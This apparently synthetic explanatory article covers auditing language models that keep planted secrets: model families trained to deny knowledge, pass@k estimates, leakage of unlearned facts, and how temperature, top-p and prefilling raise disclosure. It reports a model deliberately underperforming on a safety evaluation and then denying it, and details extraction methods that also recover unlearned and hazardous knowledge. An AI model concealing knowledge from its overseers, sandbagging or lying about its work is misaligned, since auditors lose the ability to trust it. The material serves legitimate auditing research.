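# Repeated sampling, temperature and rewording as ways to draw secrets out of language models

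## Models that keep a secret and the ways of questioning them

Secret elicitation is the task of finding out something that a language model knows and acts on but does not state by default. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) defined it in roughly these terms and introduced three families of models to practise on. Each model holds a fact, uses it, and denies having it when a user asks. The work responds to a concern that models already withhold information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for instance, deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied having done so.

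Someone who can only exchange text with a model that keeps a secret can easily question it many times. They can repeat the same question, repeat it at a higher temperature, which makes the replies more random, or reword it. They have to decide how many responses to draw before guessing the secret, and how to turn, say, a hundred responses, most of them refusals and some of them wrong, into one guess.

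### Why researchers plant the secret themselves

When nobody knows what a model is hiding, nobody can tell a confident wrong guess from a right one. Researchers therefore train a known secret into the model, so they can check the guesses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, credit Samuel Marks and co-workers with introducing such "auditing games", which score a tool on whether it uncovers what a model learned in training and will not reveal under ordinary prompting. The practice has since spread. *AuditBench* (2026) trained one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties, into Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, and used further training to make it confess less often.

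Planted secrets may be poor substitutes for natural ones. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, point out that an implanted behaviour can sit in a narrow part of the model and be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique under test. They instead studied open-weight Chinese models, which often refuse or answer falsely on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. This is closer to real concealment, but the answer key is messier. It contains more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions, which the researchers extracted from an uncensored model's responses and had another model verify. A single planted word is very well suited to measuring how often a secret gets out, but results from planted models can't show whether the same rate would hold for a secret that nobody planted.

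### Three families of secret-keeping models

Cywiński and Ryd's group fine-tuned chat models with public weights, which means they trained each model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Some of the examples teach the model the secret through replies that only make sense if it knows it. In the rest, users demand the secret and the assistant declines, so the model also learns to deny it.

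| Family | Starting model | Secret | Examples that teach it | Examples that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | one word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | 300 | 150 |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | an instruction in the prompt, written in Base64 | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | whether the user is a man or a woman | 500 | 225 |

The Taboo model plays the hint-giver in a word-guessing game. In its training conversations, the assistant gives clues (alchemists dreamed of making this, Olympic athletes chase it) while the user guesses wrong. The secret word, "gold", appears nowhere in the training data or the prompt. Training leads the model to infer the word that fits all the clues, because this makes the next clue easier to predict. In the denial examples, a user orders the assistant to say the forbidden word or proposes to drop the game, and the assistant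 apologises and offers another hint.

This design came from a smaller study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, May 2025). The study trained 20 Taboo models on the same Gemma base, each with a different common English noun as its secret word. The simulated user in the training data never guessed correctly, so the data contained only denials. Each model was meant to withhold confirmation even from a user who named the right word.

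The Secret Side Constraint model receives its secret in each prompt, as a Base64 string next to an ordinary question. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as plain characters, and anyone with a decoder can reverse it. In one training example, the user asks when smartphones first appeared, and the string decodes to an instruction to reply as a telegram. The assistant answers in clipped capitals with STOP between the phrases. Other strings set the language, length or punctuation of the reply. The model learns to obey the string and never to decode it for the user. Llama 3.3 70B could already read some Base64 before this training, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

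User Gender is the subtlest of the three. Its training questions are in the first person, and the answers consistently fit a user of one gender. When the user asks how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs, the assistant recommends 18 mg a day for most women aged 19 to 50 in the female model's data, and 8 mg in the male model's. When the user asks directly what their gender is, the assistant replies that it cannot determine such things. The researchers added 75 examples in which the user asks about the assistant's own gender, because the model had begun to confuse "my" and "your".

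Two further steps in building the models affect how far the later comparisons can be trusted. Training on a small, narrow dataset leaves traces in a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), which tools that read activations can pick up too easily. Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-bearing material for the Taboo and User Gender models. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft of their paper, and the tools looked unrealistically good on Taboo. They also checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the Taboo models to hint at any word they liked, gave the User Gender models 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on gender, and tested the Base64 model on instructions that weren't in its training data. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the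 prompt, so a questioning method's failure on them can't be explained by the model not having learned the secret.

### How a model produces a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a stopping condition ends the response. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its $T$ tokens:

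$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. A reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, but one that begins with "My secret is" may continue differently.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each step to throwing a dart at a line of length one that is divided into a piece for every token. Greedy decoding skips the throw and always takes the largest piece, so repeating a prompt gives the same response. That response may not be the most probable one overall, because greedy decoding picks only the best next token at each step. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. A high value makes them more equal, and a value near zero closely approximates greedy decoding.

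The output of commercial services varies a little even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen. The variation is unintended and a poor substitute for deliberate sampling.

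When a model samples at a temperature above zero, every token has a nonzero probability unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones. A prompt's disclosure probability, the chance that one response to it states the secret, is therefore almost never exactly zero, but it may be too small for the secret to appear in a practical number of samples.

### Reading the text and reading the activations

A black-box method sends text to the model and reads the text that comes back. Cywiński and colleagues use the term broadly to include prefilling, where the questioner writes the first words of the assistant's reply and lets the model continue, and a variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where it may not keep the secret. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, though some commercial services don't allow them. External auditors who examine models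 before release generally have only black-box access.

White-box tools read or change a model's activations. They rely on the idea that a model that acts on a secret must represent it somewhere, even when it refuses to answer.

The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into token scores, a step that normally happens only after the last layer. This gives a ranking of the tokens that the model seems to favour at that depth. When the "gold" model answered a request for a clue, "gold" ranked first in the list from layer 32, followed by several versions of "sorry". The auditor gets the top tokens from such a list, 100 in the Taboo case, and has to pick out the secret.

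A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Researchers give each feature a meaning by looking at the texts that activate it most, or at the tokens it most resembles. Many features fire on almost any text, so Cywiński and Ryd's group ranked them by

$$\bar{a}_f \, \log(1/d_f)$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the average activation of feature $f$ over the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often the feature is active in general. A strong but rare feature scores high. For the same request for a clue, the top feature concerned discussions of artificial intelligence, and the third concerned valuable materials, "particularly gold".

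### The auditor and the two kinds of prompt

An auditor reads each method's output and tries to name the secret. The October 2025 experiments used weak language models as auditors: Gemma 3 4B for Taboo and User Gender, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot decode Base64, for the Secret Side Constraint model. The researchers chose auditors smaller than the models being audited because people who oversee the most capable models will probably have to rely on weaker ones. The auditor is told what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. For the hidden instruction, a GPT-4 model grades how close each guess is in meaning, and the best grade counts. A method's score therefore depends on both what the method brought out and how well a small model read it. These auditors did badly with more than about 50 feature descriptions at once, so the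 researchers had to break the task into stages.

Standard prompts are things an ordinary user might type. "Clue me in" is a request for a hint from the Taboo model, and a request to describe a sunset can reveal the Base64 instruction through the style of the answer. For User Gender, the researchers picked questions whose best answer seldom depends on gender, such as how to sit properly at a desk. An attentive reader can sometimes infer the secret from the answers.

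Direct prompts are demands for the secret, such as fake debugging commands, announcements that the game is over, and a request to settle a bet on whether the user is a man or a woman. The model usually either discloses the secret outright or refuses. A refusal doesn't reveal which secret the model is keeping, so an auditor who sees only a refusal has a 50% chance of guessing the user's gender. Refusals also make white-box tools less effective, because a model can refuse without using the secret, and in many responses to direct prompts the activations contain little trace of it.

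Some replies neither leak the secret nor refuse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained its own Taboo-style models and sorted their responses into leaks, refusals and everything else. Models trained to be cooperative rarely named the word but usually kept playing, giving hints that didn't reveal it outright. Models trained to be strict refused much more often, especially under direct demands. This difference matters a lot to anyone planning to ask a hundred times, because a hundred hints rule out far more words than a hundred refusals do.

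### One response per trial

The October 2025 study collected many responses, but the auditor saw them one at a time. For Taboo and User Gender, each evaluation set had 100 prompts with 10 responses to each, and the Secret Side Constraint sets had 1,600 responses each. On direct prompts, a black-box method added one fresh response to the original exchange, the auditor guessed, and the researchers averaged the results over the trials. Averaging ten separate guesses measures how useful a typical response is, but not how good a single guess would be if the auditor had read all ten. Cywiński and colleagues list the use of a single response among their limitations, and add that a person or a capable model might extract the secrets simply by talking to these models for several turns. Karvonen and colleagues later reused the single-response baseline scores when they tested their own white-box tool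 on the same three families.

Other scoring rules were already in use. The Taboo study of May 2025 gave each model ten prompts and recorded whether any of the ten guesses was correct and whether the most frequent guess was correct. It used greedy decoding, so the guesses varied only with the wording of the prompts. Casademunt and colleagues drew ten responses to each question at temperature 1 and scored them both individually and as a pool. In the pooled score, a fact counts as revealed if the responses state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

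## Asking the same question many times

Suppose an auditor sends one prompt to a secret-keeping model $k$ times and opens a new conversation each time. Let $p$ be the disclosure probability for that prompt at those settings. A single response fails to state the secret with probability $1-p$. The responses don't influence each other, so the probabilities multiply, and all $k$ responses fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one of them states the secret is therefore

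$$P(\text{at least one disclosure}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the auditor has a 63% chance of seeing the secret at least once in 100 responses and a 95% chance in 300. If $p$ is 0.1%, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 responses. For small $p$, the number of responses needed for a 95% chance is close to $3/p$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ and $\ln 20$ is close to 3.

| Disclosure probability | Chance of a disclosure in 100 responses | Responses for a 50% chance | Responses for a 95% chance |
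|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same and that each response is drawn independently. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and note that it excludes methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones. The formula therefore doesn't apply when an auditor keeps arguing within one conversation, since each refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues, and $p$ changes from turn to turn. Greedy decoding makes repetition pointless, because $p$ is then either 0 or 1. At temperatures above zero, a run of near-identical refusals is not evidence that the draws are dependent. At $p$ = 0.1%, for example, 100 independent responses will contain no disclosure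 about 90% of the time.

### Estimating the chance from a limited number of responses

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, but researchers who planted the secret can count how often it comes out. The standard way to handle this problem comes from people who test code-writing models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave OpenAI's early code model Codex 164 programming problems and checked its programs automatically. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs is correct. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. One of their example problems had a single-attempt success rate of 0.5%, which by the formula above gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

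The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ responses and see whether any of them is a hit. This gives a yes or a no, which is a very noisy estimate of a probability. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number $n$ (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated what share of all possible groups of $k$ would contain at least one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

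The denominator counts all groups of $k$ responses, and the numerator counts the groups in which no response states the secret. If 2 out of 10 responses state the secret, we can estimate the chance that at least one of 3 responses would. There are 120 ways to choose 3 responses from 10, and 56 of them include neither of those 2, so the estimate is $1-56/120$, or 53%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Each group consists of $k$ independent draws and misses the secret with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected fraction of groups that miss it is also $(1-p)^k$.

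If each response has a $p$ = 1% chance of disclosing the secret, the chance that at least one of $k$ = 100 responses discloses it is 63%. Estimating this chance from a single batch of 100 responses gives a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. With 200 responses, averaging two separate batches reduces the standard deviation to 34 points, and the estimator reduces it to about 30. Even 200 responses per prompt therefore give a fairly imprecise estimate when the disclosure probability is 1%, unless researchers also average over many prompts or secrets.

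Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the at-least-one formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the small example, it gives 49% instead of 53%. The gap doesn't fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. Because the bias shrinks as $n$ grows, a method can look better than another just because more responses were drawn from it. The unbiased estimator only works for $k$ up to $n$. It also returns zero for every $k$ when there are no hits, although $p$ may well be above zero.

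### Why the average over many secrets rises more slowly

Researchers usually report an average over many secrets or prompts, and $p$ differs between them. Suppose half the secrets in a set have a disclosure probability of 2% and the other half 0.01%. The average is about 1%, for which the formula predicts 63% after 100 responses and 95% after 300. The actual averages are 44% and 51%, because the secrets in the first half come out quickly and after that the auditor is mostly sampling models that almost never disclose. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, a 2026 study of reasoning under token budgets, makes the general point that putting the mean success probability into the formula can overstate average pass@k when the probabilities vary.

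Variation in $p$ can also reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two hypothetical sets of three problems, with success probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. The average success rate after one attempt is 53% for the first set and 13% for the second, but after 20 attempts it is 67% for the first and 84% for the second. A questioning method that draws out a few secrets easily and the rest almost never can therefore outperform another method when they are compared on single responses, but do worse when they are compared on twenty.

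When enough of the probabilities lie near zero, the average follows a power law. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Let $f(p)$ describe how the success probabilities are spread over a set of problems, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$ for some positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$. For large $k$, the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then

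$$1-\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \approx c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, here just a constant. The factor $(1-p)^k$ is close to 1 when $p$ is far below $1/k$ and close to 0 when $p$ is far above it. The integral therefore roughly counts the problems whose success probability is below $1/k$, and that count shrinks as a power of $k$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it takes 100 times as many attempts to cut the unsolved share to a tenth. If every problem had a success probability of 1%, about 230 further attempts would be enough, however many had come before.

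*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already obtained power-law decay by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation on data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that safety-trained models are supposed to refuse. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, as the at-least-one formula predicts, while the average failure rates mostly followed power laws. A power-law pile-up of success probabilities near zero produces a power law in the average, and the paper also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires such a pile-up.

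Meta's Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law, because it had no group of requests with very low success rates to slow the average down. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also states this case as a theorem: if the density of success probabilities vanishes fast enough near zero, the unsolved share shrinks faster than any power of $k$.

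It is hard to say which case applies to planted secrets. Three Taboo words are far too few to show how disclosure probabilities vary between secrets, and the earlier study of 20 words used greedy decoding. It is also hard to measure how they vary between prompts. With 10 responses per prompt, a prompt with a 1% chance of disclosure would produce no hit about nine times out of ten, and would then look the same as a prompt with a 0.01% chance.

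Extrapolating from a small experiment is also risky. Kazdan and colleagues tried to predict pass@k at large $k$ from small budgets, using data with 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems. The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%, partly because a power law typically holds only at large $k$ and the early part of the curve can have a different slope. They got better predictions by fitting a beta distribution directly to the counts of hits and attempts, and by giving the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Their data could not resolve success probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and very well-kept secrets might come out less often than that.

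The same variation affects how an auditor should divide one budget among many secret-keeping models. Finishing one model before starting the next can use up the whole budget on a single secret that is hard to extract. Meir and colleagues proved that it is better to make one attempt on each unsolved problem, drop those that are solved, and repeat. When $\alpha$ is below 1, which they describe as the common case, working to completion gives diminishing returns, while cycling gives steady growth as long as the pool of problems is large. Their proof extends to imperfect checkers if the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one, but the method still needs a checker, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret may not have one.

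### Measurements on suppressed knowledge

The fullest measurements of disclosure under repeated sampling come from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular facts. Researchers had mostly tested unlearning with greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) also considered random sampling, using a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten the material under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10%. Actual leakage may have been lower than this bound. A later benchmark, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), includes plain random sampling among its methods for recovering unlearned knowledge.

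Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of responses. They score each response between 0 and 1 by how much of the true answer it contains. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the scores of $k$ independent responses to one question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Leak@$k$ is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ responses. When each score is either 0 or 1, it equals pass@$k$. For graded scores, the researchers apply the pass@$k$ estimator at every possible threshold and add up the results, which amounts to averaging the highest score over all groups of $k$ responses. If three responses score 0, 0.2 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.67. The researchers drew 200 responses per question and calculated leak@$k$ for $k$ up to 128.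 When they repeated the whole evaluation of one model 25 times, the standard deviation stayed below 0.007.

The main test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained a small Llama 3.2 model on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. A separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives leak@k at temperature 1 for the 400 questions about those 20 authors.

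| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% | 0.359 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 0.293 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% | 0.135 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% | 0.141 |
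| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 0.006 |

The last five rows are unlearning methods. NPO, for example, penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers more probability than it did before unlearning. The NPO model's leakage rises from 21% with one response to 75% with 128. Leakage rises more slowly because $p$ varies between questions. If all 400 questions had a disclosure probability of 20.6%, 8 responses would reveal 84% of the answers, but the measured figure is 48%.

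Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise each row with the curve

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_k$ is the leakage with $k$ responses. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast the part that hasn't leaked yet shrinks. With NPO's value of 0.223, every tenfold increase in $k$ leaves about 60% of it. The curve fits NPO well, predicting 73% at $k$ = 128. It fits LoUK badly: it predicts 29% at $k$ = 8, where the measured value is 20%, and 52% at $k$ = 128, where the measured value is 60%. Anyone who used that fitted curve to choose a budget would expect too much from a few responses and too little from many.

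The model in the second row never saw the 20 authors, yet its leakage rises from 17% to 62%. The authors are fictional, so the answers marked correct must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judging model. NPO is only 12 points above this control at $k$ = 128, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK are below it, so much of the growth in the table can't count as recovered knowledge. Planted secrets carry the same risk, because a model that names enough common nouns will eventually say "gold" even if no one trained it to hide that word. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless it is compared with how often a copy of the model without that training says the same word.

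Two further tests show that drawing more responses can reveal much more, but doesn't help much when unlearning has badly damaged the model. On MUSE-News, which has 100 questions about BBC news stories, leakage under NPO rose from 23% to 94%, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. On WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, leakage rose with $k$ under another method, RMU, but stayed flat at 26% under NPO, about what random guessing would give with four options. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time. Its free-form answers were gibberish, and the judge found no leakage in them.

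RULE, the researchers' own method, uses repeated sampling as a defence. It draws many responses from the unlearned model, adds the ones that leak to the material to be forgotten, and trains the model again. After three rounds on TOFU, leakage with 128 responses was 4%. A developer who wanted a model to keep a secret could presumably do something similar, which would make disclosure less probable on the prompts that an auditor is likely to repeat.

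### Why average leakage hides the change

Average leakage barely differs between greedy decoding and sampling, which is the most useful result for judging single-response comparisons. For the NPO model on TOFU, it was 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% at temperature 1. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that sampling makes almost no difference.

Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by what happened under greedy decoding. In 81% of cases the greedy response had not leaked, and for these questions average leakage rose from 0 to 10.7% under sampling. In the other 19% the greedy response had leaked, and average leakage fell from 100% to 62.4%. The two changes almost cancel out:

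$$0.81\times 0.107 + 0.19\times 0.624 \approx 0.205$$

For someone who can ask many times, a drop from 100% to 62% hardly matters, because a few repetitions make up for it. A rise from 0 to 10.7% matters much more, because facts that greedy decoding would never have revealed can now come out. If each of those questions had that probability, 20 responses would reveal about 90% of the answers. The measured curve rises more slowly because the probabilities vary, but it keeps rising. Cywiński and colleagues scored their black-box methods by averaging over single responses, which doesn't show this change.

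### How the first sensitive token leads to the rest

A model can leak a suppressed fact whole because it doesn't have to overcome the suppression at every token. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 responses to each question at temperature 1 and looked at the ones that leaked. One question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of 0.18. Once it had written the "4", the next digit had a probability of about 0.64, and the last digits about 0.86 each. These are averages over only two responses, so the exact values are rough, but the correct digits clearly become much more likely once the answer has begun.

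This follows from the way a language model multiplies token probabilities. The probability of a complete disclosure is the probability of starting it times the probability of finishing it after that start. If the second factor is near 1, the disclosure probability is about as large as the chance of drawing the first sensitive token. Greedy decoding never draws that token if another one is even slightly more probable, so the rest of the answer stays out of reach. Sampling draws it occasionally, and the chance of having drawn it at least once grows with every repetition. (The researchers also varied temperature and the cut-off for unlikely tokens, and leakage grew very little when both settings were low.)

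A one-word secret such as "gold" may be fully revealed once the model writes that word, so the critical step is probably the opening of the reply. After writing "The word is", the model has to continue with some word, and its training on hints makes "gold" a likely one. Prefilling supplies such an opening, so there is no need to sample until the model produces one.

### Unlearned facts and secrets still in use

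Unlearning tries to remove a fact, and a model that has lost the fact can still do everything else its developers want. A secret-keeping model still uses its fact, so it must still know it. If such a model produced a flat curve like NPO's on WMDP, the reason would have to be very effective denial training rather than lost knowledge.

Some unlearning methods come close to this situation. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined PO, a method that mainly teaches a model to answer "I don't know". With ordinary decoding, the private facts seemed to be gone. When the researchers restricted greedy decoding to the scores of tokens relevant to the private attribute, they found the model had forgotten only 3% of the facts. This test needs access to token scores, which not every black-box auditor has, but it shows that private facts can stay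 almost fully intact behind a trained refusal.

Leakage rates from unlearning don't necessarily apply to secret-keeping models, and they could be too high or too low. A secret-keeping model's knowledge is intact, which should make disclosure more likely once it starts to answer, but training on hundreds of explicit denials should make it less likely to start. When an unlearned model fails to state a fact, its response usually reveals little about what the fact was, whereas a Taboo model's hints narrow down the secret word. Pass@k counts only outright disclosures, so it understates what an auditor could learn from those hints.

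## Raising the sampling temperature

Repeating a prompt doesn't change its disclosure probability, but raising the temperature does. Let $z_i$ be the score that the model gives to token $i$. At temperature $T$, the sampling program draws that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between them, so unlikely tokens gain probability and likely ones lose it. The order of tokens from most to least likely is the same at every temperature.

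### A refusal, a secret and a thousand irrelevant tokens

Suppose the model is about to write the first token of its reply. A refusal token scores 10, the secret scores 3, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score 0 each.

| Temperature | Refusal | Secret | All irrelevant tokens | Secret against one irrelevant token | Secret's share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 0.09% | 4.3% | 20 to 1 | 2.0% |
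| 1.5 | 43.8% | 0.41% | 55.8% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 0.39% | 86.7% | 4.5 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.26% | 97.0% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.3% |

The secret becomes more likely at first because the refusal loses probability. It then becomes less likely because the irrelevant tokens, which are so numerous, gain more than it does. Differentiating the formula shows where the turn comes:

$$\frac{d \ln p_i}{dT} = \frac{\bar z - z_i}{T^2}, \qquad \bar z = \sum_j p_j z_j$$

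Here $\bar z$ is the average score, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising the temperature makes a token more likely as long as its score is below that average. At $T$ = 1 the average is about 9.6, while the secret's score is 3. The average falls as the temperature rises and reaches 3 at about $T$ = 1.65, where the secret's probability peaks at 0.43%. Because the average only falls, no token's probability can have more than one peak.

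The gain is large for anyone who can recognise the secret, for example by trying it as a password. Raising $T$ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the number of responses needed for a 95% chance of disclosure from about 3,400 to about 730.

Raising the temperature can make the secret appear more often, but it also makes the secret harder to recognise among the other tokens for an auditor who doesn't already know it. In 1,000 responses at $T$ = 1.5, the secret appears about four times on average, and two or three irrelevant tokens appear at least that often by chance. At $T$ = 3, the secret appears two or three times, while about 75 irrelevant tokens appear three times or more.

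### What happens over a whole response

A disclosure usually takes more than one token, and the program applies the same temperature to all of them. Suppose the secret needs one further token, which scores 10 while 1,000 irrelevant tokens each score 0. The model writes the needed token 96% of the time at $T$ = 1, 44% of the time at $T$ = 1.5 and 13% of the time at $T$ = 2. The probability of the complete secret therefore rises from 0.08% at $T$ = 1 to 0.18% at $T$ = 1.5, then falls to 0.05% at $T$ = 2. If the secret needs three such tokens, its probability falls from 0.08% at $T$ = 1 to 0.04% at $T$ = 1.5.

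Randomness helps most at the first token of the reply, where a model trained to refuse is very likely to start an apology. Once the model has begun to disclose the secret, as in the driving-test example, the right continuation is usually the likely one, so randomness mostly introduces errors. An auditor who can prefill could sample many openings at a high temperature, then feed each one back as the start of the reply and let the model continue at a low temperature.

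High temperatures also make text worse in a way that the formula for a single token doesn't capture. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is higher when the model is less certain about what comes next. As they raised the temperature, entropy climbed slowly and then jumped. When they forced the model to follow the text that greedy decoding had produced, entropy stayed low at the same temperatures, so flatter probabilities alone can't explain the jump. Most of it came from the text the model had already written, because an ill-fitting token makes further ill-fitting tokens more likely, although the model sometimes recovers. Du and colleagues treat the jump as a sign that response quality has collapsed.

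### Discarding unlikely tokens

Most sampling programs can discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The program then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. In Du and colleagues' formula, tokens are discarded after the division by temperature, so the temperature affects which ones are kept.

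In the worked example, top-p sampling with $p$ = 0.95 makes disclosure impossible at $T$ = 1, however many times the auditor asks, because the refusal token alone has a probability of 95.6% and the program discards everything else. At $T$ = 1.5 the refusal token has a probability of only 44%. To reach 95%, the program also has to keep the secret and about 900 of the irrelevant tokens, so it discards almost nothing.

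Min-p sampling can do much better in this example. At $T$ = 2 the secret is 3% as likely as the refusal, and each irrelevant token is 0.7% as likely. A threshold of 1% removes all the irrelevant tokens and keeps the secret, whose probability rises to 2.9%, more than 30 times what it was at $T$ = 1. But the same threshold removes the secret at $T$ = 1 and keeps every token at $T$ = 3. The method also depends on the secret scoring higher than all the irrelevant tokens, and in a real model some other nouns would probably outscore it. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell whether a threshold has removed it along with the irrelevant tokens.

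Reisizadeh and colleagues tested their unlearned models with combinations of temperature and top-p, setting each to 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.0. Top-p had the larger effect. On the questions about invented authors, leakage hardly grew with the number of responses at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it grew clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. For a question about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930, the most revealing of 128 responses from the NPO model gave a wrong name at top-p 0.2 and the right one at top-p 1, with the temperature fixed.

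On the BBC news stories, raising either temperature or top-p increased leakage, though top-p again had the larger effect. On the questions about hazardous biology, the RMU model showed the same pattern, while the NPO model's curve stayed flat under every combination of the two settings.

Top-p explains much of this. At a top-p of 0.2, the top-ranked token is the only one left if its probability is above 20%, so decoding is almost greedy wherever one token is clearly the most likely. The leaks at temperature 0.2 probably come from near ties, because at that temperature a token that scores just 1 point below the top token has less than 1% of its probability. The grid also stops at temperature 1, the usual default, so it shows that low randomness hides leaks but not whether higher temperatures would reveal more.

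### Whether a larger budget calls for a higher temperature

For one secret and one prompt, the best temperature doesn't depend on the number of responses. If $p is the chance that a single response discloses the secret, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses does is $1-(1-p)^k$. This rises with $p$ for every $k$, so the best temperature is the one that maximises $p$.

When one temperature has to serve many prompts or secrets, the best choice can depend on how many responses are sampled. Suppose raising the temperature lowers an easy prompt's disclosure probability from 50% to 20% and raises a hard prompt's from 0.1% to 1%. With one response to each prompt, the average chance of a disclosure falls from 25% to 10.5%. With 100 responses to each, the easy prompt is almost certain to produce a disclosure at either temperature, and the average chance of at least one disclosure rises from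 55% to 82%. A larger sampling budget therefore favours the temperature that works best for the hard cases, which is not always a higher one.

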